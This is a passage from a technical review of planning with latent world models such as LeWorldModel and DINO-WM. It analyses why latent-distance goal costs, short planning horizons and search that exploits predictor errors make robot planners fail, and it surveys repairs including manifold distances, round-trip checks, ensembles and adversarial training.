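Poor predictions could have explained the drop, so Singh ran the predictor forward along recorded clips and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% of this baseline at 25 steps and 19% at 75 steps. Recorded actions are an easier test than plans selected by a search, but the predictor did not break down within the range the planner used.

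Singh then encoded images of known positions and compared distances in latent space with distances on the floor plan, for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
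| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

Latent distance rises mostly within the first 40 units from the goal and is nearly flat beyond 80. Past about 120 units it falls slightly, by about 4% from the peak to the last band, so a planner there can lower its cost by moving away from the goal. The flat stretch probably does as much harm, because the planner has little to follow there except irregularities in the cost.

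The planner's failures fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started, with a median of 1.41 times the original distance.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, mapped the cost of 1,882 positions for individual goals in the same task. They found a basin of low cost around each goal, but also false basins far away, and in every failed episode the dot got stuck in one region far from the goal. One run ended in the lowest-cost 3% of positions, 83 pixels from the goal along the shortest path, and another ended in the lowest-cost 5%, 93 pixels away. These runs come close to gaming, since the true cost is low but the dot never reaches the goal.

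When You et al. used the simulator to compute the exact outcome of every candidate plan, the success rate with latent distance fell by 5 to 8 points at all three goal distances they tried. Part of that drop could be chance, since they used 100 pairs of start and goal and a single planner seed. But if poor predictions had caused the failures, exact ones should have raised the success rate.

### Why a readable position is not enough

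The encoder had kept the dot's position. A linear readout that Singh fitted to the same latents recovered it with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.72 units.

A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a robot is p metres along a corridor from its goal, and the encoder returns

z = (0.1p, cos p, sin p)

with p in radians for the last two numbers, which go round a circle as the robot moves. The goal latent is (0, 1, 0), and the squared distances to it are:

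1 metre from the goal: 0.93

3 metres from the goal: 4.07

5 metres from the goal: 1.68

A robot 3 metres from the goal can more than halve its cost by driving farther away, to 5 metres. A readout that multiplies the latent's first number by 10 still recovers the position exactly. As with the tipped cup, the latent contains the information, but that information contributes very little to the latent distance.

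LeWorldModel's latents seem to curve in a similar way. You et al. mapped them to two dimensions using several standard methods. Methods that rely on which latents are close neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms, but those that try to preserve overall spread or straight-line distances folded the floor plan onto itself.

Latent distance was most reliable at short range, so it should work better for guardrails than for goals. A goal cost has to put distant states in the right order, whereas a guardrail of the kind *AnySafe* describes, which keeps the robot away from anything similar to a known danger, only has to be accurate near that danger.

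### Replacing only the cost

Singh next changed only the cost, keeping the same encoder, predictor and search. The simpler replacement applies the position readout to the predicted and goal latents and takes the distance between the two positions. It raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%.

The other replacement is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latents. Singh trained it on pairs of images from the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the label, so training required no position data. It raised success on distant goals to 98%, the same rate as for nearby goals. Even with a third of the usual time limit, the planner reached 92% of them, compared with 20% for latent distance.

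The network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the readout did, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99. But straight-line distance is the same with or without a wall, so the readout doesn't account for the wall. Among pairs of positions equally far apart, the network's estimate was 24% higher when the wall separated them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. The network's higher estimates across the wall may explain why planning worked better with it, although the gap between 88% and 98% is only five episodes out of 50.

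The ranking reversed on the weights that Maes and colleagues released. With those weights, the planner reached 14% of the distant goals using latent distance, 70% using the position readout and 34% using the learned network. Singh attributes the reversal to the difference between real and predicted latents. The network was trained on real images, but the planner applies it to predictions. Its error was 74% higher on predicted latents than on real ones with the released weights, but only 3% higher in the reproduction.

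Adding predicted latents to the network's training data cut the gap to 11%, but the 34% was measured after this correction, so the explanation is probably incomplete. A linear readout may make smaller errors on unfamiliar latents. Anyone who uses a readout in a guardrail should also test it on predicted latents, because a high R² on camera images is weak evidence of accuracy there.

Singh tested four sets of weights, each from a single training seed, in one simple environment. Success on distant goals rose with the rank correlation between latent and true distance, from 14% at a correlation of 0.42 to 26% at 0.45, 66% at 0.85 and 80% at 0.87. The models also differed in how many past frames they used, how they represented actions and how they normalised pixels, so Singh cannot tell which difference mattered.

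The model with the lowest one-step prediction error reached 26% of the distant goals, and the model with the highest error reached 80%, so a developer who chose between them by prediction error would have picked the worse planner.

### Short-sighted scoring

Distance to a goal can be a poor planning cost even when it is measured perfectly. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The planner predicted the results of five control steps and ranked actions by how close they brought it to a target. In one experiment, they replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored each plan by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. With the learned world model, success at twenty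 steps was 40%.

Neither the encoder nor the predictor can be at fault in the simulator runs, because the planner used neither. The trouble is that progress often requires a detour. Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry a cup around an open cupboard door to reach the shelf, and the costs are true distances:

straight towards the shelf: 30 cm away after five steps, and still 30 cm after twenty, because the door blocks the way

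around the door: 70 cm away after five steps, and 0 cm after twenty

A planner that looks five steps ahead chooses the straight path and gets stuck behind the door, but it goes around the door if it looks twenty steps ahead.

This is short-sighted scoring, not gaming in the strict sense. The cost correctly measures the cup as 30 cm from the shelf, and the robot never reaches a low cost without doing its job. Looking further ahead removes the problem. A long enough search would also escape the false basins in TwoRoom, since only the goal has a cost of zero, but there the cost mismeasures how far the dot is from the goal. The two faults can occur together. The TwoRoom planner was also short-sighted, since it looked 25 steps ahead towards goals 100 steps away. But the position readout solved 88% of those episodes with the same 25-step lookahead, which suggests that the latent distance caused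 most of the failures.

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how far ahead a score can guide the choice of actions. They compared an expert's next five actions with 100 random alternatives and looked for the most distant target at which the expert's actions still outranked at least 90% of the alternatives. For five encoders, this range was five to ten steps, but an expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range.

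Longer rollouts and nearer targets both helped. With a five-step rollout and a picture of the finished task as the goal, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes. A thirty-step rollout raised the success rate to 47% with the same amount of computation. Keeping the five-step rollout but using intermediate targets five steps ahead raised it from 30% to 76%.

LeCun's proposal to plan at several levels of detail would supply such intermediate targets. In the experiment, the targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, and Alrasheed and colleagues consider it an open problem to find them without an expert.

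### Whether the score or the search fails

A planner can also fail because it never considers a good plan. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often the real weakness. They kept LeWorldModel's encoder and latent distance, replaced its predictor with the true dynamics, and recorded the candidates that CEM considered. The planner still failed in 87 TwoRoom episodes and 139 Cube episodes. In 86 of the TwoRoom failures and 127 of the Cube failures, no candidate at either of the two recorded planning steps reached the goal. When a batch of candidates contained a successful one, latent distance ranked a successful candidate first at least 95.6% of the time.

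Those counts are weaker evidence than they look. Each CEM round samples around the best-scoring candidates from the previous round, so the score strongly influences which candidates appear later. A batch with no successes may mean that the search never came near a good plan, or that the score led it away from one. When a batch did contain successful candidates, they made up about 93% to 95% of it, so a random pick would have succeeded almost as often as the top-ranked candidate.

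Another experiment by Gao and colleagues is more convincing because it leaves the cost unchanged. They started CEM from the actions of a similar recorded demonstration instead of from zero. With the learned predictor and latent distance as the only cost, success rose from 87.7% to 98.2% on TwoRoom and from 66.2% to 88.3% on Cube. On Reacher, the same change lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so starting from a demonstration does not always help.

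Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated score and search by carrying out every candidate from CEM's last round. They used the released weights of DINO-WM and of JEPA-WM, a related planner. The table shows their results for JEPA-WM with a small search of 320 action sequences and the standard search of 9,000, when the planner plans only once per episode:

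| Task and search | Some final candidate succeeds | Cheapest one succeeds | Random one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, standard | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T, standard | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall, small | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall, standard | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

With the small search, the score was the main problem in PointMaze, where the planner had usually found a successful plan but often ranked an unsuccessful one higher. On Push-T and Wall, the search was the main problem, because most batches contained no successful plan. After the standard search, the best-scoring candidate was no better than a random one from the same batch. By then the search had used the score to shape the whole batch, and the score was no longer useful for choosing among the remaining candidates.

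To check how much of the bad ranking came from the predictor, Zhang and Li also applied latent distance to the images the candidates actually produced. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. For the final candidates of the small search, using real images reduced regret from 0.61 to 0.06 in PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. So the bad ranking in PointMaze came mostly from wrong predictions, while on Push-T the distance itself was a poor guide.

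The fairest comparison changes either the search or the cost and holds the other constant. You et al. gave CEM four times as many candidates, and success with latent distance rose by at most 3.2 points on the most distant goals of four tasks. When they kept the search and changed the cost, success on the most distant TwoRoom goals rose from 27% to 95%, so the cost is clearly the larger problem for those goals. The episodes of Gao et al. were probably easier, since the unmodified planner already solved 87.7% of them. A demonstration can also start the search outside a false basin that more random candidates would not escape.

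### Learned and reshaped goal costs

The method behind that jump from 27% to 95% measures distance along the surface on which the latents lie, which mathematicians call a manifold. In the corridor example, the latents form a curve, and the length of the curve from the goal is about 3.0 at 3 metres and 5.0 at 5 metres, so the order is right again. You and colleagues estimate this length in four steps:

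1. Encode 5,000 training images.
2. Link two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.
3. Attach the goal latent and each predicted latent to their nearest points in this network.
4. Use the length of the shortest path between them as the cost.

On the most distant goals, success rose from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on Cube and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. Even with exact predictions, success reached only 74% on Cube and 36% on Push-T. You et al. suspect contact is the difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but can't lift it.

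Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, keep the straight-line distance but apply it only to the more predictable directions in latent space. They model the change from one latent to the next as

z′ = Az + noise

where A is a matrix they fit to recorded data. Since SIGReg keeps the variance of every direction at about 1, a direction that shrinks by a factor λ at each step must receive fresh noise with variance 1 − λ². For λ = 0.99 that is 0.02, and for λ = 0.5 it is 0.75. They keep the directions with the least noise and leave out the rest.

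In a test with a longer planning horizon, computing the cost from only the latent directions that are predictable from the previous latent raised success from 60% to 97% in TwoRoom and from 42% to 97% in a U-shaped maze, with little gain on Push-T, Cube or Reacher. It made no difference in a model trained without a term like SIGReg. In a kitchen, this projection might remove a bystander from the cost, because a person's movements are hard to predict from the previous latent.

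Other groups train the distance itself. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains the world model together with a network that estimates the number of steps from one latent to another. The estimate is directed, like the distance in Sense. Planning with it solved every TwoRoom episode, compared with 97.4% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, it solved 69% of episodes, compared with 86% for plain latent distance in the same trained model, even though it ranked pairs of states by elapsed time more accurately. Nearly all of its failures came after the pusher had touched the block, when success depends on small differences in position and angle.

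Similarly, Zhang and Li found that two scorers they trained ranked a fixed set of candidates better than latent distance did, but neither raised the success rate.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, whose authors include LeCun, leave the formula alone and train the encoder to suit it. They want the distance d between a state s and a goal g to reflect the number of steps still to go, so for each recorded step from s to s′ they train the encoder towards

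d(s, g) = 1 + γ d(s′, g)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In a two-room task with small steps, success rose from 55% to 63%, and to 71% with a directed distance. In random mazes the corresponding rates were 54%, 49% and 63%.

Destrade and colleagues expect the distances to be less accurate for states far from the goal, partly because discounting flattens them. With γ = 0.98, for example, a step toward the goal lowers the distance by 1 when the goal is one step away, but by only about 0.14 when it is a hundred steps away.

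Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, adjust the latents with a small adapter network that learns from the planner's attempts. The planner first starts near the goal, where latent distance works, and then progressively farther away. After a successful attempt, training lowers the cost of later observations relative to earlier ones. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In two-room episodes with the goal in the other room, successes rose from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25.

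### How much of the cost stays fixed

| Repair | What the planner minimises | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|
| Position readout | Distance between positions | The readout, from labelled images |
| Distance along the manifold | Shortest path through a network of latents | 5,000 stored latents |
| Projection | Distance in the kept directions | One matrix and the number of directions |
| Estimated number of steps | Output of a neural network | The whole cost function |
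| Value-shaped latents | Distance between latents | An encoder trained to suit the cost |
| Adapter | Distance between adjusted latents | A network trained on the planner's attempts |

Of these repairs, only the estimated number of steps replaces the distance formula. The others keep a fixed formula and use data to choose what it measures. Engineers could make any of these costs immutable, as LeCun requires, by freezing both the cost and the encoder before deployment. But the quality of each cost is limited by the recordings used to build it. You et al., for instance, did not test goals outside the region their stored latents cover.

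The repairs also differ in how easy they are to check. An engineer can compare a position readout with a tape measure. The adapter's labels are harder to check because they depend on the planner's behaviour. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also use the current adapter to rank observations from failed attempts, so an early mistake can influence later training. If this training continued after deployment, the agent would again have a way to shift a trainable cost.

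In LeCun's architecture, the critic could estimate the number of remaining steps. Suppose the intrinsic cost is 1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, and 0 from then on. The total future cost is then the number of steps to go, which the critic is trained to predict. But the fixed cost is the same for every plan that does not reach the goal within the planner's horizon, so it cannot help the planner choose between them. The planner would therefore rely on the trainable critic for most of the way, even though the immutable cost defines success.

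## When the planner finds plans the model wrongly rates as good

A planner can choose a bad plan even if its cost ranks real outcomes perfectly, because it applies that cost to predicted outcomes. The predictor makes errors, and a search for the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose predicted cost is too low because of those errors. Choosing such a plan violates the fourth of the five premises, that the predictions for the chosen plan come true.

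### How a search selects errors

For every candidate plan,

predicted cost = true cost + error

Suppose the kitchen robot compares two ways of carrying a cup. The first has a true cost of 5 and an error of +2, so its predicted cost is 7. The second has a true cost of 7 and an error of −2, so its predicted cost is 5, and the robot picks it. The two errors average zero, but the chosen plan costs 2 more than predicted, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

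The effect grows with the number of candidates. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, work it out for N plans that all have the same true cost, with errors drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The plan with the lowest predicted cost then looks better than it is by about

σ × √(2 ln N)

The formula gives √(2 × 5.70) ≈ 3.4σ for the 300 plans in one CEM round and √(2 × 9.10) ≈ 4.3σ for the 9,000 plans in a full search of 30 rounds. If every plan has a true cost of 10 and σ is 1, these values make the best of 300 appear to have a cost of 6.6 and the best of 9,000 a cost of 5.7, but either will have a cost of 10 when the robot carries it out. The formula is exact only for very large N, and the averages for 300 and 9,000 plans are closer to 2.9σ and 3.8σ.

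On these assumptions, searching 30 times as many plans adds only about 0.9σ. The problem is worse when the model predicts familiar plans more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Suppose 290 of the 300 plans are familiar, with σ = 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with σ = 3. Even if the unfamiliar plans truly cost 2 more, one of them will have the lowest predicted cost about three times in four.

A guardrail is subject to the same selection. Suppose a readout wrongly passes only 1 in 250 dangerous plans. If the search considers 300 dangerous plans and the readout's mistakes are independent, the readout has about a 70% chance of passing at least one. If a dangerous plan that passes also takes the shortest route, the planner will prefer it to every safe plan.

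The formula assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true costs, and that the set of candidates does not depend on the errors. A real search breaks these assumptions. An error shared by all candidates doesn't affect which one the planner chooses, so σ refers only to the part of the error that differs between candidates.

CEM's first round satisfies the condition on candidates because it draws plans at random. But the elites it selects score well partly because of favorable errors, and the second round samples around them. Since a neural network tends to make similar errors on similar plans, the new candidates tend to have favorable errors too. This similarity also means that 9,000 candidates amount to far fewer than 9,000 independent draws, which should reduce the effect. However, later rounds can move into regions with little training data, where σ is larger. For a full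 CEM search, 4.3σ is therefore neither an estimate nor an upper limit.

Jia and colleagues tested DINO-WM on short robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, subtracting each plan's predicted cost from its true cost. A positive difference means the model rated the plan too highly. The median difference was −0.58 for an action sequence known to solve the task, −0.14 for the lowest-cost of 100 recorded demonstrations, and +0.29 for the lowest-cost of CEM's final candidates. The model typically overestimated the cost of the plan that worked and underestimated the cost of the one that CEM found.

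The cost formula worked well on these tasks when applied to the images that the robot actually reached, separating successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94. Its AUC dropped to 0.54, close to chance, when it was applied to the model's predictions. The pattern was similar in a simulated kitchen, with two world models trained on recordings of real robots. The AUC fell from 0.89 on actual outcomes to 0.55 on predicted ones for DINO-WM, and from 0.97 to 0.38 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

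### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, followed the search round by round. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. They compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them.

Tian and colleagues used the released weights of DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM without retraining them. In the main experiments, CEM ran a full search of 30 rounds. They executed the current plan after every round, each time from the same starting state, whereas benchmarks usually execute only the final plan.

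On Wall, where a dot has to pass through a door to reach its goal, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11. The same pattern was milder in LeWorldModel, whose success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

The cost formula never changed in these runs, and the encoder and predictor weights were the same in round 30 as in round 11. An immutable cost in LeCun's sense would have made no difference, because the planner gamed the predicted cost just by searching for longer.

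The search often found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed. On Wall, at least one round produced a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52%. Tian and colleagues could compare predicted costs for 61 of the 64, and in all 61 the model rated the failing plan as better than the earlier plan that worked.

To see how the errors came to dominate the selection, they also executed 50 candidates from a single round. In round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly on error. This is the kind of adversarial search that Byrnes predicted for agents with frozen costs.

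The problem does not affect every planner. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, including model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages candidate plans and gives more weight to lower-cost ones. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round of the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

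These results help explain why CEM has a reputation for being robust. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared CEM with a gradient-based planner. Both lowered the predicted cost in PointMaze, but only CEM also lowered the true cost. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems in PointMaze. CEM seems to be robust on that task but not on Wall.

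Gradients can lead a planner to errors more directly. If optimism is the true cost minus the predicted cost, then

downhill direction of predicted cost = downhill direction of true cost + uphill direction of optimism

Each step therefore improves the plan, increases the model's optimism about it, or does both. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a planner that steers a four-legged robot through a maze. The planner works at three levels of detail, similar to the hierarchy LeCun proposes. The first 10 gradient steps lowered the true distance to the current target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the distance was 23.4, but the optimism had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

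### Why bad plans look normal

One might hope to recognise these plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tried several scores on problems that CEM had solved at some point, and asked how well each score separated later plans that still worked from those that had turned bad:

| Score | AUC on Wall | AUC on Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
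| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best of two scores computed from the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores, which are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, did little better than chance because the model predicted ordinary-looking futures for plans that would fail. For all but one of the bad plans on Wall, and for 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planner had searched for this kind of end state because the goal is an ordinary image.

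Restricting the actions was not enough either. Some bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range in the data. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the share stayed at 16% because only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. Clipping also lowered success from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom.

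Part of the result on Wall comes from an error in the released training data. Each unit of action moves the dot two units in the images but only one in the stored positions, which the model also learns from. The model therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the dot's position, and the bad plans rely on this error by using actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and continued training, success rose to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The same extra training on the uncorrected positions hardly helped.

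Wall accounts for four of the seven badly affected combinations, so the overall results might be better with clean data. But LeWorldModel also lost 47% of its solved problems on Reacher and 16% on Cube, where Tian and colleagues report no such labelling error. The mistake on Wall is also realistic. Nobody would have noticed it from the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out recordings), which looked normal, but the search still found it.

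### The round-trip check

A plan contains something that an adversarial image lacks, namely the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted outcome. Tian and colleagues use this in what they call a round-trip check:

1. The predictor turns the planned actions into a sequence of predicted latents.
2. A small second network looks at two consecutive predicted latents and estimates the action that would lead from one to the other.
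3. The planner compares this estimate with the action it had planned and adds a penalty for the mismatch.

The world models in these experiments predict one latent for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same place, so the two latents can reveal only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, the second network explained 96% of the variance in these sums, while a version that tried to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average. With s(aₜ) for the sum of the actions in block t, h for the second network and H for the number of blocks, the check minimises

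predicted cost + λ × average over the H blocks of ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Suppose the actions in one block add up to a 10 cm push, but the two predicted latents look like those before and after a 4 cm push. The mismatch is 6 cm, so the block adds its square, 36, to the sum that is divided by H. The planner can still choose the plan, but only if its predicted cost is low enough to offset the penalty.

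The table gives the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning. For MPPI, the share of lost problems is for the average plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan, as in the released version.

| Model and task | Search | Solved problems lost by the end | Final success | Final success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
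| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
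| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations that lost many problems, and five of the gains were statistically significant. It lowered success in five of the other six, so Tian and colleagues recommend it only for planners that need it. The second network took only 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and planning took only 0.2% and 3.1% longer, respectively. On Wall, the check achieved most of the improvement that came from correcting the training data, and it didn't require anyone to know about the mislabelled positions.

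A stronger search may still get around the check. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from about 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, though it held steady on TwoRoom and rose slightly on Cube. The planner now minimises the sum of two learned quantities, and a bad plan can make both small. The check also catches only errors that show up in the robot's own actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a person will step out of the way, the predicted arm movements can still match the planned ones perfectly.

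*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives a Push-T example in which CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of the expert's actions, but with a largest action 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner adds a second term to the latent cost. It applies a readout to the last two predicted latents and penalises any difference between the result and the goal's measured state. Together with a better starting point, a gradient search and a limit on the actions, this raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. The readout can correct a misleading latent distance, but it uses the same predicted latents as the original cost, so if the predictor wrongly places the block at the goal, both terms will be low.

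### Why a low average error is not enough

A better predictor would seem to be the obvious remedy, but what counts as better depends on where one measures the error. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove what a planner needs. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and P(u) its predicted cost. Let û be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and u\* the plan with the lowest true cost. If no candidate's predicted cost is off by more than G, then

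D(û) ≤ P(û) + G ≤ P(u\*) + G ≤ D(u\*) + 2G

The first and last steps switch between true and predicted cost, which differ by at most G. The middle step holds because the planner chose û for its low predicted cost. If no prediction is off by more than 0.5, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 1 higher than the best plan's.

G is the largest error over every plan the search might consider, whereas training minimises an average error over recorded data. If a model predicts 999 plans exactly and gets one wrong by 10, its average error is 0.01, but G is 10 and the guarantee allows a loss of 20. The training average also leaves out states missing from the recordings, so a model can predict all its training data perfectly and still make arbitrarily large errors on those states.

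The direction of the error also matters, although an average of squared errors treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the model overestimates the cost of a dangerous plan, the planner avoids the plan for the wrong reason, but no harm follows. An underestimate creates what You, Zhang and colleagues call a hole, which draws the search toward the dangerous plan.

They also trained twelve small world models on TwoRoom and Push-T. Validation loss had almost no rank correlation with planning success (0.024), while accuracy on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Twelve models is a small sample, and choosing among them by this accuracy worked no better than choosing by success directly. But Tian and colleagues saw something similar. When they recomputed some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the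 share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, offer one reason why a model with low prediction error can still rank plans badly. For many plans from the same starting state, they split the prediction error into a part that all plans share and a part that differs from plan to plan. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that differs gave a better ranking of the plans than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. LeWorldModel benefited more from correcting the shared part on Push-T and on one version of Reacher.

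Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, seem at first to contradict all this, because they prove that a low training error does limit the damage. Under their assumptions, the loss in the probability of reaching the goal is at most

2 × T × K × √R

where T is the number of steps, R is the training error for the worst action, and K measures how well the data cover the relevant states. Both R and K are worst cases, so the theorem does not say that a low average is enough. K grows when the robot starts from situations that are rare in the data. With T = 5, K = 10 and R = 0.0001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, since no probability can fall by more than 1. The theorem also assumes that each action has a single possible outcome, which is a poor description of a kitchen with people in it.

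### Replanning from fresh observations

A robot that takes a new image every few steps can replan instead of following a bad plan to the end. Replanning raised CEM's success from 0.64 to 0.70 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.85 on TwoRoom. On Wall, success reached 0.88 with the second plan, but the released protocol there stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans start to deteriorate. Adding the round-trip check raised success on Cube further, to 0.81, so replanning alone had not removed the problem.

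A new image corrects the robot's starting point but not its predictor, so the next search can exploit the same prediction error or a different one. Liu, Fang and colleagues measured the gradient planner's growing optimism while it was already replanning. On a version of Push-T, giving that planner 67% more steps to reach the goal changed its success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Replanning protects least against sudden harm, where a guardrail matters most. It can help a robot correct the path of a cup that is drifting off course, but not if the first action knocks the cup over or brings a knife into somebody's face. Each new search can also select a dangerous error. If one search in 100 selects a harmful first action because the model rates it as safe, and the searches are independent, a robot that replans 100 times has about a 63% chance of carrying out at least one such action.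 A stronger planner would probably make this worse, since each search would explore more of the model's errors.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to penalise a plan when the model's predictions about it are uncertain. But JEPA world models usually give no measure of uncertainty. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) calls them "deterministic by design", and they return a single predicted latent whether the situation is familiar or not.

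The standard remedy, which *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) describes, is to train several predictors and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The planner then minimises

average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

Suppose three predictors all put the cost of a familiar plan at 5, but put the cost of an unfamiliar one at 1, 4 and 7. A planner that compared only average costs would choose the unfamiliar plan, which averages 4. If the planner also adds λ times the standard deviation of the predictions, which is 3 for the unfamiliar plan, then with λ = 1 that plan's cost rises to 7 and the robot takes the familiar plan.

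Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, still well short of the 0.76 with the round-trip check. Predictors that learn from the same mislabelled positions will probably make the same mistake and therefore agree. Instead, You, Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that grows with distance from the training data. For the bad plans on Wall and Cube, this penalty would have been small if it were computed only from the predicted end state, because that state nearly always resembled a real image.

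Like the cost it is meant to protect, the penalty is vulnerable to a stronger planner, because more search finds more plans that all the predictors wrongly rate as good. A larger λ makes such plans harder to find by keeping the robot close to what it has seen before. This is useful around people, but it also stops the robot from doing anything new. Feng and colleagues' planner instead seeks out uncertain regions because a hidden goal may be there, which raised success by up to 22%. An agent that is supposed to both explore and stay safe needs some way to decide whether to penalize or reward uncertainty.

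### Training against the planner

Developers could also let the planner find the model's errors and then train on them. Agrawal and colleagues tested two versions of this with DINO-WM and a gradient planner. In the first, they ran the planner, used the simulator to find where its plans really led, and added these corrected examples to the training data. Success rose from 68% to 88% in PointMaze, although the gap between predicted and true cost did not shrink there. Success stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall.

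This result is discouraging for the most direct form of the defence, which in a real kitchen would also require carrying out the bad plans. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not close the gap, because the predicted cost still has many small dips where a gradient search can get stuck.

Their second version needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds a small change to the latent and the action that increases the prediction error as much as possible, and trains the predictor on the changed input. In symbols, with δ and η for the two changes, training minimises the largest value of

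‖g(zₜ + δ, aₜ + η) − zₜ₊₁‖²

over all δ and η within a fixed limit. Success with the gradient planner rose to 98% in PointMaze, 96% on Wall and 92% on Push-T, matching or beating CEM in about a tenth of the time.

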